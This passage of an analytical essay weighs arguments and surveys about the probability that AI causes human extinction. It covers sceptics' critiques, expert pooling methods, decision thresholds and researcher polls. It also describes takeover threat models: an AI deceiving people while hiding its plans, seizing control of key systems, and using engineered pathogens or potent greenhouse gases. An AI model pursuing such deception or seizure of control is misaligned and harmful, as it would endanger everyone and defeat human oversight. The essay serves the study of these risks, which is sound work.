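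But in the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. This is a claim about the direction of a risk they have just said nobody can estimate, and it needs evidence as much as Hubinger's does. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, sets out their own view that AI will be transformative in the way electricity and the internet were, and that people should not think of it as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, disputes several parts of that view, including the idea that strict speed limits hold back AI progress. Neither side can test its view of the coming decades the way physicists tested their understanding of carbon dioxide.

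A government that refuses to use a probability still has to decide what to do. If it does nothing because the estimates are poor, it has in practice treated the risk as tolerable. Governments pay for telescopes to look for dangerous asteroids, although the chance of a civilisation-ending impact this century is far below 0.38 percent. The asteroid estimate is much more reliable, but the telescopes are also cheap, so little is lost if no asteroid comes. The poor quality of the AI estimates is a stronger objection to a ban on training new models than to a measure such as paying for safety research.

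### "No one knows how to build AGI"

Narayanan and Kapoor stop short of saying that the danger is small. Six philosophers and computer scientists do say so. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, were responding to the alarm that followed Coxon's resignation. Their argument has four steps:

1. The chance of an AI catastrophe is significant only if AI companies will soon build AGI.
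2. Nobody knows how to build AGI, and there is no evidence that AI systems will work it out for themselves.
3. Therefore any rational estimate of p(doom) is minuscule.
4. Climate change is a documented danger, and the race to build AGI is making it worse.

They conclude that the race itself is a bigger threat than the AGI at the end of it.

Their opening premise fits Christiano's warnings well, since an AI takeover within three years would require extremely capable systems very soon, but it fits other warnings less well. Scribner reports that experts generally worry about two broad paths to catastrophe, in which humans either lose control of powerful AI or use it as a weapon. A system that was excellent at biology and mediocre at everything else would not count as AGI, but it might still help someone make a pathogen. "Soon" matters only for predictions about the next few years, and the forecasting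 tournament asked about extinction by 2100.

The second premise mainly responds to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress because AI systems do the research that improves AI. Hattiangadi and colleagues attribute to the paper a firm prediction for 2028, but it makes the weaker claim that full automation of AI research within a few years "should be taken seriously". They answer that progress could stall for lack of better hardware, data or model designs, or of a breakthrough in cognitive science that nobody has yet imagined. They add that if anyone knew how to build AGI, they would have done it already. But a company could know how to build it and still need years to get the chips and electricity.

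They also ask why machines should be able to build something more intelligent than humans when humans cannot. Newport makes the same complaint in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. But people regularly build machines that outdo them. The best chess engines would beat their own programmers, and by late 2026 AI systems had solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Newport also calls the idea of self-improving AI a trope that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s. The idea's age is no argument against it, since Arrhenius's calculation was about as old when physicists vindicated it.

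AI systems were also doing a good deal of AI research by then. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI systems completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March. So Hattiangadi and colleagues were wrong to write in November that there was no evidence that AI systems could work out how to reach AGI. They could more fairly have said that the evidence was incomplete. OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers can complete, and a system that does a quarter of the work under supervision may still depend on people for the most important ideas.

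Even if they are right that nobody has a route to AGI, it does not follow that the probability is tiny. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed talk of getting power from atoms as moonshine. Leo Szilard read a report of the speech, thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards, and nine years later helped to build the first reactor. A known route does not guarantee success either. Physicists have understood how fusion powers the Sun since the 1930s, but engineers have still not built a commercial fusion plant. In AI, companies have often made progress without a blueprint, by training larger networks on more text and then finding out what the networks could do.

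To conclude that the overall risk is below one in a million, a sceptic who thinks AGI would have a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe if it arrived would have to be 99.999 percent sure that it is not coming in the period in question. A sceptic who was only 95 percent sure would be left with a risk of 0.5 percent, slightly above the superforecasters' median. Hattiangadi and colleagues call the prospect of AGI "highly uncertain", which does not justify calling the rational p(doom) "vanishingly slim", as they do in the same article.

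The one good argument for calling the probability of AGI "minuscule" doesn't apply, because AGI has some evidence behind it. The argument is that claims with no evidence, such as an alien landing next year, deserve tiny probabilities because there are endless claims of that kind and nearly all are false. For AGI, human brains show that a physical system can have general intelligence, companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars trying to build one, and their systems are improving in ways that outsiders can measure. This evidence doesn't make AGI certain, or catastrophe likely if AGI comes.

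The climate half of their argument is much better supported. They cite a United Nations report that warming will exceed 1.5 degrees and could reach 2.8 by the end of the century, and they expect fossil fuels to supply most of AI's additional energy in the short run. But the comparison is weaker than it looks. They put AI's share of world energy consumption at 3 percent by 2030, whereas the International Energy Agency projects that all data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours that year. That is roughly 3 percent of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. AI's contribution to warming is real but modest. A reader could also accept all their climate evidence without concluding that AGI is safe.

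### How hard it is to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to examine whether AI could exterminate humanity, leaving aside whether it would try. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025) describes their starting hypothesis, that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered to be wiped out, and their search for a way to prove it wrong.

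Nuclear weapons alone would not cause human extinction. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all farmland. Billions might die, but some people would survive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population. A single pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill close to 100 percent, and the main obstacle would then be reaching communities that had isolated themselves.

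Vermeer's team also concluded that ordinary human-caused warming would not cause extinction, because some people could survive near the poles, whereas Hattiangadi and colleagues call climate change an existential risk in its own right. But industry can make greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide, and some of them last for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the world's annual production of plastic, would make the whole planet uninhabitable.

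Vermeer thinks none of these outcomes could happen by accident. An AI system would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and survive without humans to maintain it. He thinks people could plausibly build a system with all four abilities, even unintentionally. Still, he opposes shutting down AI development because he thinks the benefits are too valuable to give up over a highly uncertain catastrophe. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases, improve monitoring for pandemics, and pay for AI safety research.

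Narayanan and Kapoor find this kind of work missing from most estimates. Readers can check the number of warheads and the tonnage of gas without trusting Vermeer's intuition. His calculations show where an AI system would have difficulty causing extinction, but they cannot yield a probability of extinction because they don't estimate how likely a system is to make the attempt.

The Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group, replied that Vermeer had answered the wrong question. *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) points out that conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 percent of the country's nine million people. An AI system that gained control of humanity in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to kill everyone. The Observatory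 also objects that an AI system smarter than people need not limit itself to three methods that people have thought of.

The point about control weakens the reassurance in Vermeer's survival figures, but Rotterdam is a poor model for it. The German army had already invaded, soldiers and officials then had to run the country, and the occupation ended five years later. An AI system would need some equivalent of those soldiers and officials, and it would have to keep control much longer. The objection about unknown methods is harder to assess, because nobody could ever check the claim that a superior intelligence would find a way that humans cannot think of. The Observatory admits that this is a frustrating feature of the subject.

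### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Sebastian Benthall, a researcher who builds models of social and economic systems, complained two days after Coxon's resignation that people were arguing about "AI risk" without saying what the risk was. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a standard formula:

R = H × E × V

Here H is the probability of a hazard, E (exposure) is the value of what it could damage, and V (vulnerability) is the share of that value that would be lost. If a town has a 1 percent chance of flooding each year, the buildings in the flood zone are worth 100 million dollars and a flood would destroy 30 percent of their value, the expected loss is 300,000 dollars a year. The IPCC divides climate risk into the same three parts, which lets hydrologists study the water while engineers study the sea walls. For AI, the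 parts differ a great deal between scenarios:

| | Coastal flood | Pandemic engineered with AI's help | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A storm surge | Release of a lethal virus | An AI system that seeks control |
| Exposure | People and buildings on low ground | Everyone the virus can reach | Human control of governments, industry and weapons |
| Vulnerability | Weak sea walls | Slow detection and too few vaccines | Insecure computers and dependence on AI |

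People who warn about AI often group different outcomes together. Benthall mocks Marks's phrase about extinction or something similarly bad because he cannot think of anything similarly bad. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes another example from the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who gave "maybe 20%" odds that misaligned AI would disrupt ordinary life within a year. Shlegeris's figure covered death, enslavement and collateral damage such as a major war, which are risks an insurer would price separately.

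Benthall also argues that the direct hazard in many scenarios is a virus or a nuclear weapon, and that AI only makes it cheaper or more likely. Virologists, not AI researchers, know whether an extinction-level virus is possible. If it is, someone may eventually make one without AI. He therefore finds it odd that people are alarmed about AI when they could be demanding stronger public health institutions and nuclear disarmament.

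Defenders can answer that carbon dioxide is also an indirect hazard. People worry about it because it makes many direct hazards, such as floods, worse at once, and AI could do the same for viruses, cyberattacks and wars. Benthall treats a virus invented with AI as much the same problem as one invented somewhat later without it, but ten more years might be enough to build the vaccine factories. Viruses spread by themselves, as Chan and colleagues note, whereas people have to manufacture and administer vaccines.

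In a takeover, by contrast, the AI system is the direct hazard, as Benthall accepts. His formula would also fit this case poorly. The height of a storm surge does not depend on where the sea wall is weakest, but a capable AI system could look for weaknesses and exploit them, so nobody could estimate the hazard and the vulnerability separately and multiply them. This problem does not undermine Benthall's practical suggestion that researchers study how people could sabotage an AI system's supplies of energy and components, and who would pay its running costs while it tried to dominate everyone. Engineers and economists could start on those questions without first agreeing on a p(doom).

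## The case that expert disagreement is itself a reason for caution

Some of the people most alarmed about AI acknowledge that experts are divided. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In the book's online supplement, under the heading *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, they say the lack of consensus is a sign of an immature technical field.

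Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI with the Manhattan Project, where practically every scientist would have agreed that thermonuclear war could be a global catastrophe. Of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award for neural networks, Hinton and Bengio warn about superintelligence, while LeCun dismisses the danger. A field's immaturity is usually reassuring, because physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter could not have built a bomb. But AI companies can make more powerful models without understanding how they work. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to physicists building ever larger bombs while arguing about how the bombs work. They admit that disagreement does not prove their thesis, and say only that it is "not evidence that things are fine". They tell readers to weigh the arguments to find out who is right.

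The Manhattan Project comparison is a little unfair, since it is easy to agree that a working weapon would be terrible in a war. A closer parallel is Edward Teller's worry in 1942 that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. His colleagues settled the matter by calculating how fast burning nitrogen would lose energy. Hinton and LeCun have no such calculation, which supports the view that the field is immature. But they also disagree about how fast AI will improve and how people will respond, and experts in mature fields often disagree on such questions too.

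In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of the opposite mistake, reasoning that AI will be fine because nobody can predict how it will go. Cowen's defenders read him as making a narrower point, that deep uncertainty counts against any particular scenario, including extinction. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI* observes that radical uncertainty ought to make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. That applies to Yudkowsky and Soares too, whose book title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves little room for doubt. Disagreement among experts is a reason to avoid extreme probabilities, and whether a moderate probability justifies action depends on the downsides of that action.

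### The decision threshold

Weather forecasters have a standard rule for acting on doubtful forecasts. *Predictability and economic value* traces it to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström, whose father Knut had raised the laboratory objection to Arrhenius. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L, which otherwise happens with probability p. Taking the precaution costs C every time, and going without it costs pL on average. So the precaution is worth taking when

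p > C/L

In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent. People should take it whenever the chance of bad weather is above 10 percent, even though the weather may turn out fine most of the time.

Most precautions against AI would reduce the risk without eliminating it. If a precaution removes a fraction r of the risk, the threshold rises to C/(rL). For example, governments might spend 1 percent of a year's world output, about 1.2 trillion dollars, on making AI safer. If each of 8 billion lives is worth 100,000 dollars, far less than rich countries assume when they plan roads, extinction would cost 800 trillion dollars. If the spending removed the whole risk, the threshold would be 0.15 percent, and both the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent and the AI experts' 3 percent would justify it. If the spending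 removed only a tenth of the risk, the threshold would be 1.5 percent, and only the AI experts' estimate would justify it.

A precaution can therefore make sense even if experts disagree on the probability, as long as their estimates fall on the same side of the threshold. This is the best argument for acting without a consensus, but it still requires meaningful estimates, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone has them. The rule also can't be tested for extinction the way forecasters can test it, by checking after a season whether following it saved money.

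Governments accepted a version of this reasoning for climate change. In 1990 the IPCC's first report said that unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect was unlikely for a decade or more. The scientists who wrote it nevertheless urged immediate cuts in emissions (Malay Mail, 2022). Article 3.3 of the 1992 climate convention says that governments facing serious or irreversible damage should not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone precautions (UNFCCC, *Full Text of the Convention*). The book chapter *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence* quotes the political scientist Bentley Allan, who thinks scientists got climate change onto the agenda by describing uncertain but potentially catastrophic consequences, and not necessarily by reducing the uncertainty.

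The precedent has limits. The same sentence of Article 3.3 says measures should be cost-effective, so governments still have to compare C with L. The provision also applies only where there is a threat, so anyone who cites it in the AI debate still has to argue that the threat is real.

### Combining divided experts

When the experts' estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, a government has to combine them or choose between them. Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent and another puts it at 50 percent. The plain average is about 25 percent. The main alternative is to take the geometric mean of the odds, p/(1 − p), which are 1/999 for the first expert and 1 for the second. The square root of their product is about 0.032, which converts back to a probability of about 3 percent. If the threshold for a precaution is 10 percent, a government would therefore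 act if it used the plain average but not if it used the geometric mean.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, use these same two numbers to defend the lower answer. They assume that the experts are calibrated, meaning that events an expert calls 0.1 percent likely happen one time in a thousand. A calibrated expert must have very strong evidence to give a number that low, whereas an expert who says 50 percent may simply not know. But nobody has shown that any expert is calibrated about human extinction, and an expert who began by thinking catastrophe very unlikely would need a lot of evidence to reach 50 percent.

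*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues the other side, for people who trust the experts but don't know which one to believe. If one engineer gives a bridge an even chance of collapsing today and another says one in a billion, the geometric method yields about 0.003 percent, but most people would still stay off the bridge. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that averaging is correct when each number applies to a different possible case and nobody knows which case is real. If the experts have independent evidence about the same case, one should multiply their odds and correct for the prior, the probability they both started from.

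| Method | When it makes sense | Result for 0.1% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | One expert is right, and nobody knows which | 25% |
| Average the odds geometrically | Both experts' log odds are twice what their independent evidence supports, from a prior of 50% | 3% |
| Multiply the odds, with a prior of 50% | The experts have independent evidence | 0.1% |
| Multiply the odds, with a prior of 0.1% | The experts have independent evidence | 50% |

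The last two rows use the same method and experts but different priors. With a prior of 50 percent, the worried expert has learned nothing and the sceptic has learned a great deal, while a prior of 0.1 percent gives the reverse.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, explain why listing the properties that any fair method should have does not identify a neutral one. One attractive property is that the result should be the same whether the experts hear new evidence before or after someone combines their views. Suppose both experts learn something that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. They move to about 1 percent and 91 percent, which average to 46 percent. But applying the same evidence to the original average of 25 percent gives 77 percent. The geometric method gives 24 percent either way.

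Another attractive property is that the combined probability of catastrophe should depend only on the experts' probabilities of catastrophe. Plain averaging has this property, but the geometric method does not. If the sceptic divides the remaining 99.9 percent into 98.9 percent for no AGI and 1 percent for harmless AGI, while the worried expert gives these outcomes 1 percent and 49 percent, geometric pooling over all three outcomes raises the combined probability of catastrophe from 3 percent to 12 percent, although neither expert has changed their mind about it. When there are more than two outcomes, only plain or weighted averages have this property and also preserve any opinion that all the experts share. However, those averages fail the test about new evidence unless one expert gets all the weight. Dietrich and List consider averaging defensible as a fair procedure, but not as a way of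 finding the truth.

Experts can also manipulate the result by misstating their estimates. The worried expert could say 99 percent and raise the plain average to 50 percent, while the sceptic could say one in a billion and lower the geometric result to almost zero. Dietrich and List (2023), in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, prove that outside trivial cases, experts can manipulate any method that preserves consensus and doesn't simply follow one person.

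Hinton has put the risk at more than 50 percent on his independent judgement, but he usually tells the public 10 to 20 percent to allow for colleagues who are less worried. Anyone who averages his public figure with those colleagues' estimates counts their opinions twice.

### Fear without limit and the cost of delay

Critics worry that this kind of reasoning lets any sufficiently vivid fear justify any sacrifice. If the loss is infinite, C/L is zero, and even the slightest chance of that loss justifies caution. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* compares the case against building AI to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven outweighs any earthly sacrifice. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* replies that the comparison does not fit risks of one in ten, one in a hundred, or even somewhat lower. Thing of Things' *AI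 risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that the problem arises at odds like one in a sextillion, where people reason badly and have to consider countless other remote possibilities, some of which favor the opposite choice.

This is a reply to critics who object to small probabilities as such, but not to Hattiangadi and colleagues, who think the probability of an AI catastrophe is minuscule. Putting a finite value on the loss also helps, because the threshold then never reaches zero and each precaution's expected benefits have to outweigh its drawbacks. But people who count all possible future generations make L so large that the problem returns.

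False alarms also do harm, because people stop listening to warnings. Roulston and Smith (2004) added this effect to the forecasters' rule and found that it can be better to issue warnings only at a probability higher than C/L. For AI, this is a better reason to limit public alarms than to delay safety work done without publicity.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to start the debate, now makes the most serious objection about the harm that caution could do. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, because everyone alive today will die eventually and superintelligence might cure ageing and disease.

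In Bostrom's simplest model, people now have about 40 years left on average, and those who survived the arrival of superintelligence would have about 1,400. If p is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, building it increases life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any p below 97 percent. Bostrom does not call a 97 percent risk acceptable, and the model leaves out a great deal, including everyone not yet born. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about existential risk, calls the position abhorrent. He thinks people should at least "be asked for permission before we set the world on fire", and he considers it wishful thinking to put the extinction risk as low as 1 percent under present conditions.

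The 97 percent figure also comes from comparing building superintelligence now with never building it, an option few governments are considering. About 60 million people, or 0.75 percent of the world's population, die each year. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a one-year delay that lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points would save more of the people now alive than would die because of it. A year of good safety research might lower the chance that much, though simply waiting a year probably would not. Bostrom himself often favours a short delay. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best course under many settings of his models is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

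### The burden of proof

Article 3.3 stops governments from using uncertainty as an excuse for delay, but it does not require polluters to prove anything. A stronger form of precaution shifts the burden of proof. NASCO (1997), the intergovernmental body for Atlantic salmon, describes the precautionary principle as moving that burden from those who want to protect the environment to those whose plans might damage it. Chatonsky wants a similar shift for AI, and a 2025 public statement on superintelligence called for a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely. Under such a rule, developers have to show that experts agree a system is safe, so continuing disagreement is enough to stop them.

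A commenter on Astral Codex Ten called the dispute over this burden "null hypothesis football". One side assumes the risk is zero until someone proves otherwise, the other assumes it is high, and each wants the other to have to prove its case. The threshold offers a way to resolve this, because the case for making developers prove safety gets stronger as the possible loss becomes larger and harder to reverse. Drug companies already have to test their products before selling them, but they can start with a few dozen volunteers. Nobody can first test for the loss of human control over the world on a similarly small scale.

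The Manhattan Project's physicists faced a burden like this when they considered whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance had been above about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who did early calculations on the question, insisted there had never been any chance. The physicists could meet the burden because they shared a theory they could use to answer the question.

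If AI is as immature a field as Yudkowsky and Soares say, its researchers cannot yet do the same, and requiring a consensus on safety would amount to a ban of unknown length. Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome that. Amodei opposes a general pause and wants governments to require outside tests of each powerful system and block those that look too dangerous. Developers could pass such tests without settling every dispute about superintelligence, but the tests would offer less assurance than a real consensus. An agreement that AI is safe would also have to meet Miller's conditions. If most of the people agreeing worked for AI companies, outsiders would have as much reason to doubt it as to doubt a tobacco industry consensus on passive smoking.

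## What surveys of AI researchers show

Hinton and LeCun disagree about whether AI could destroy humanity, but their dispute doesn't show what most AI researchers think. A public dispute can hide a consensus, as it did when a few prominent physicists rejected human-caused warming while nearly all climate scientists accepted it. Several teams have polled thousands of AI researchers and found no similar consensus. Most think AI is unlikely to cause human extinction, but most also don't call the chance negligible, and their estimates vary enormously.

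### The AI Impacts survey

Most people who cite a figure take it from the AI Impacts survey. In October 2023, Katja Grace's team wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. 2,778 people took part, which the team counts as 15 percent of those it contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports their answers.

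The team asked all participants to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst outcome was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each participant also answered one of three more direct questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". These questions, which appear in the 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, differed in the cause or period they specified.

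| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, caused by "future AI advances" within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" outcome, assuming machines that outdo people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

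The mean answer to the question in the top row was 16.2 percent, more than three times the median. A few very high answers can produce a gap this large. If ten researchers answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70 percent, their median would be 5 percent and their mean 16.3 percent. The median better describes a typical researcher. A government that gave every researcher's estimate equal weight would use the mean, but the mean's reliability depends heavily on whether the people who answer 70 percent know something the others don't.

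Sixty-eight percent of participants thought good long-run outcomes were more likely than bad ones, although nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Most participants (70 percent) wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. They were split on speed: 35 percent would have been most optimistic if AI progress slowed down over the next five years, and 39 percent if it sped up. Campaigners who quote the 5 percent figure seldom mention that 55 percent of participants thought people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

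AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025, Grace described the results as "coming soon", but new surveys published in March 2026 still compared their findings with those from 2023. The answers people cite today therefore predate the developments that alarmed Amodei and Christiano in 2026.

### How much the wording matters

Grace's team gave people different versions of a question to look for framing effects, which are changes in answers caused by wording rather than content, and found some large ones. One question asked people to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad." The mean for that outcome was 9 percent, compared with 16.2 percent for the direct question about extinction or disempowerment. The first figure should have been higher, because "extremely bad" is a broader category and the question told people to assume that the machines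 exist. Having to divide 100 percent among five outcomes probably lowered the estimate for the worst one.

The median answer to the question about losing control was twice as high as the median for AI causing extinction in general, even though losing control is only one of the ways that could happen and so can't be more likely. This is weaker evidence of an error in reasoning than it seems, because different people answered the two questions, and chance could easily produce a gap between 47 and 51 percent. Many people also answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5 to 10 percent.

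Questions about dates produced a much wider gap. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two should happen at about the same time. The 69-year difference suggests that the forecasts depend on how the question is worded, so the 5 percent figure deserves some suspicion too.

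Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how a survey asks for them. When the Forecasting Research Institute polled members of the public in 2023, people who answered in percentages gave a median of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100. People who answered in the form "1 in X" gave a median of 1 in 15 million. AI researchers are presumably better with numbers than the public, but some may also have written 5 percent to mean "unlikely, though I can't rule it out".

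Some researchers disliked the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* includes criticism of the framing from Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and from Tim van Erven, who took part and later regretted it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that her team tested its questions on people who thought aloud as they answered, and that the median was 5 or 10 percent however the team asked. This is a good answer to the objection that one loaded question produced the result. But all four versions mention extinction, and researchers who had never considered it before the survey still had to give a number.

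### The researchers who did not reply

Six out of seven researchers did not reply. Suppose that 45 percent of those who did, about the middle of the range in the table, put the risk at 10 percent or more. They make up 0.15 × 0.45, or about 7 percent, of everyone the team contacted. The replies alone are therefore compatible with a true share of everyone contacted anywhere from 7 percent, if none of the 85 percent who did not reply hold that view, to 92 percent, if all of them do.

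Neither extreme is believable, and a little algebra shows how lopsided the replies would have to be to get near one. Let p be the true share of researchers who put the risk at 10 percent or more, and suppose that such researchers were r times as likely to reply as the others. Then

p/(1 − p) = (0.45/0.55)/r

The true share of worried researchers is 29 percent if they were twice as likely as others to reply, and 62 percent if they were half as likely. It would be as low as 10 percent only if they were more than seven times as likely to reply, with about 68 percent of them taking part compared with 9 percent of everyone else.

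A sevenfold difference is hard to believe because the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Recipients who opened the survey did not see the word "extinction" until the third page, and 95 percent of those who answered anything continued to the end. The differences that AI Impacts could measure were also much smaller. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and expected fewer extreme outcomes of either kind. People who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84 percent of the average rate and gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate made the results slightly less alarming.

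Safety researchers probably replied more often than others, but there were not enough of them to produce the result. Only 10 percent of participants said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest of theirs. Even if all of them put the risk at 10 percent or more, 39 percent of the other participants must have done so too. Participants who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median as everyone else, 5 percent. This eases the concern about bias, but it also raises doubt about how much expertise the headline figure reflects.

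Some researchers don't reply because they object to the survey. Grace knows of a few, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they might be a tenth of those who don't reply. If so, and if none of them would have put the risk at 10 percent or more, the estimated share of researchers who do would fall only from 45 to 41 percent. A reasonable guess for the true share is between 30 and 60 percent, which allows for a twofold bias in either direction.

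Self-selection biases survey results far more when people know the subject in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a Harvard audience that answered nearly the same question as the researchers in the top row of the table. Before the event, the audience's median answer was around 50 percent, ten times the researchers' figure. Slightly different wording and two more years of AI progress may explain some of the gap, but the audience was also not a random sample, since its members had chosen to attend an event about AI and extinction.

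Polls of climate scientists also miss people who don't respond, but Cook's team could check the polls against thousands of abstracts, which were available whether or not the scientists who wrote them had answered a poll. Nobody can check the AI surveys this way, because very few papers at machine learning conferences mention extinction.

### A 5 percent chance and a 3 percent worry

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, used an open-ended question. In the summer of 2024, they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online repository and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 replies by hand into about 50 categories, allowing up to three for each reply.

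| Worry | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Environment | 1.3% |

More researchers named hype as their biggest worry than named extinction. The 3.4 percent for extinction is a somewhat narrow count, because people who wrote about alignment, superintelligence, loss of human agency or safety in general were mostly counted in other categories. Including all of them would raise the share to at most 12 percent.

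O'Donovan and colleagues think Grace's AI Impacts survey treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that asking them for probabilities hides their uncertainty and diversity. The second criticism is unfair to Grace's team, which stresses how widely its participants disagreed. Grace answers that O'Donovan's survey had a response rate of 4 percent and discarded a fifth of its completed questionnaires. O'Donovan's team reports 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The team analysed 4,260 responses, about 4 percent of the number of people it invited.

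A researcher can truthfully give both answers, so better response rates would not have made the results agree. A cyclist in London might say that she worries most about her bike being stolen and also, if asked, that she has some chance of being killed by a lorry. People tend to worry about things that are happening now, that they can picture, or that they might be able to do something about. The open question also allowed only one worry, so a danger that every respondent ranked second would have received no mentions.

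Grace's participants ranked the dangers in much the same way. About half of them rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh for extreme concern, behind inequality and biased hiring. The two teams got similar answers when they asked about worry, and extinction became prominent only when they asked for a probability.

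It is still odd for a person to see a 5 percent chance that everyone will die and worry more about deepfakes. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that such people have not taken in their own estimate. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, another page of their book's online supplement, says that even 5 percent should be an obvious cause for extreme alarm. A sceptic would say instead that people's worries show what they believe, and that the 5 percent was a polite way of saying it won't happen. Grace's data could help here, because the participants who rated the eleven scenarios also gave a probability of extinction. It should be possible to check whether those who gave high probabilities were the ones who worried about misaligned AI.

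The UCL team overstated its result by presenting it to the public under the title *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. Most people would probably name money or their children if asked for their single greatest worry, but that wouldn't mean they are unconcerned about cancer. The survey does show that very few AI researchers share the priorities of Hubinger or Christiano, and that 87 percent thought the technology's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

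### Who counts as an expert

Climate pollsters can easily identify experts on the cause of warming because thousands of scientists publish research on it. It is much less clear whom to ask about human extinction caused by AI. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their participants are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and may know little about the politics and economics that will also affect the outcome. Other groups have given quite different answers.

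| Group | Year | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Authors at leading AI conferences and one journal | 2023 | 5% for extinction or disempowerment |
| Authors at two of the same conferences | 2019 | 2% for an "extremely bad" outcome of human-level AI |
| Specialists in existential risk | 2022 | 4.75% for extinction by 2100 |
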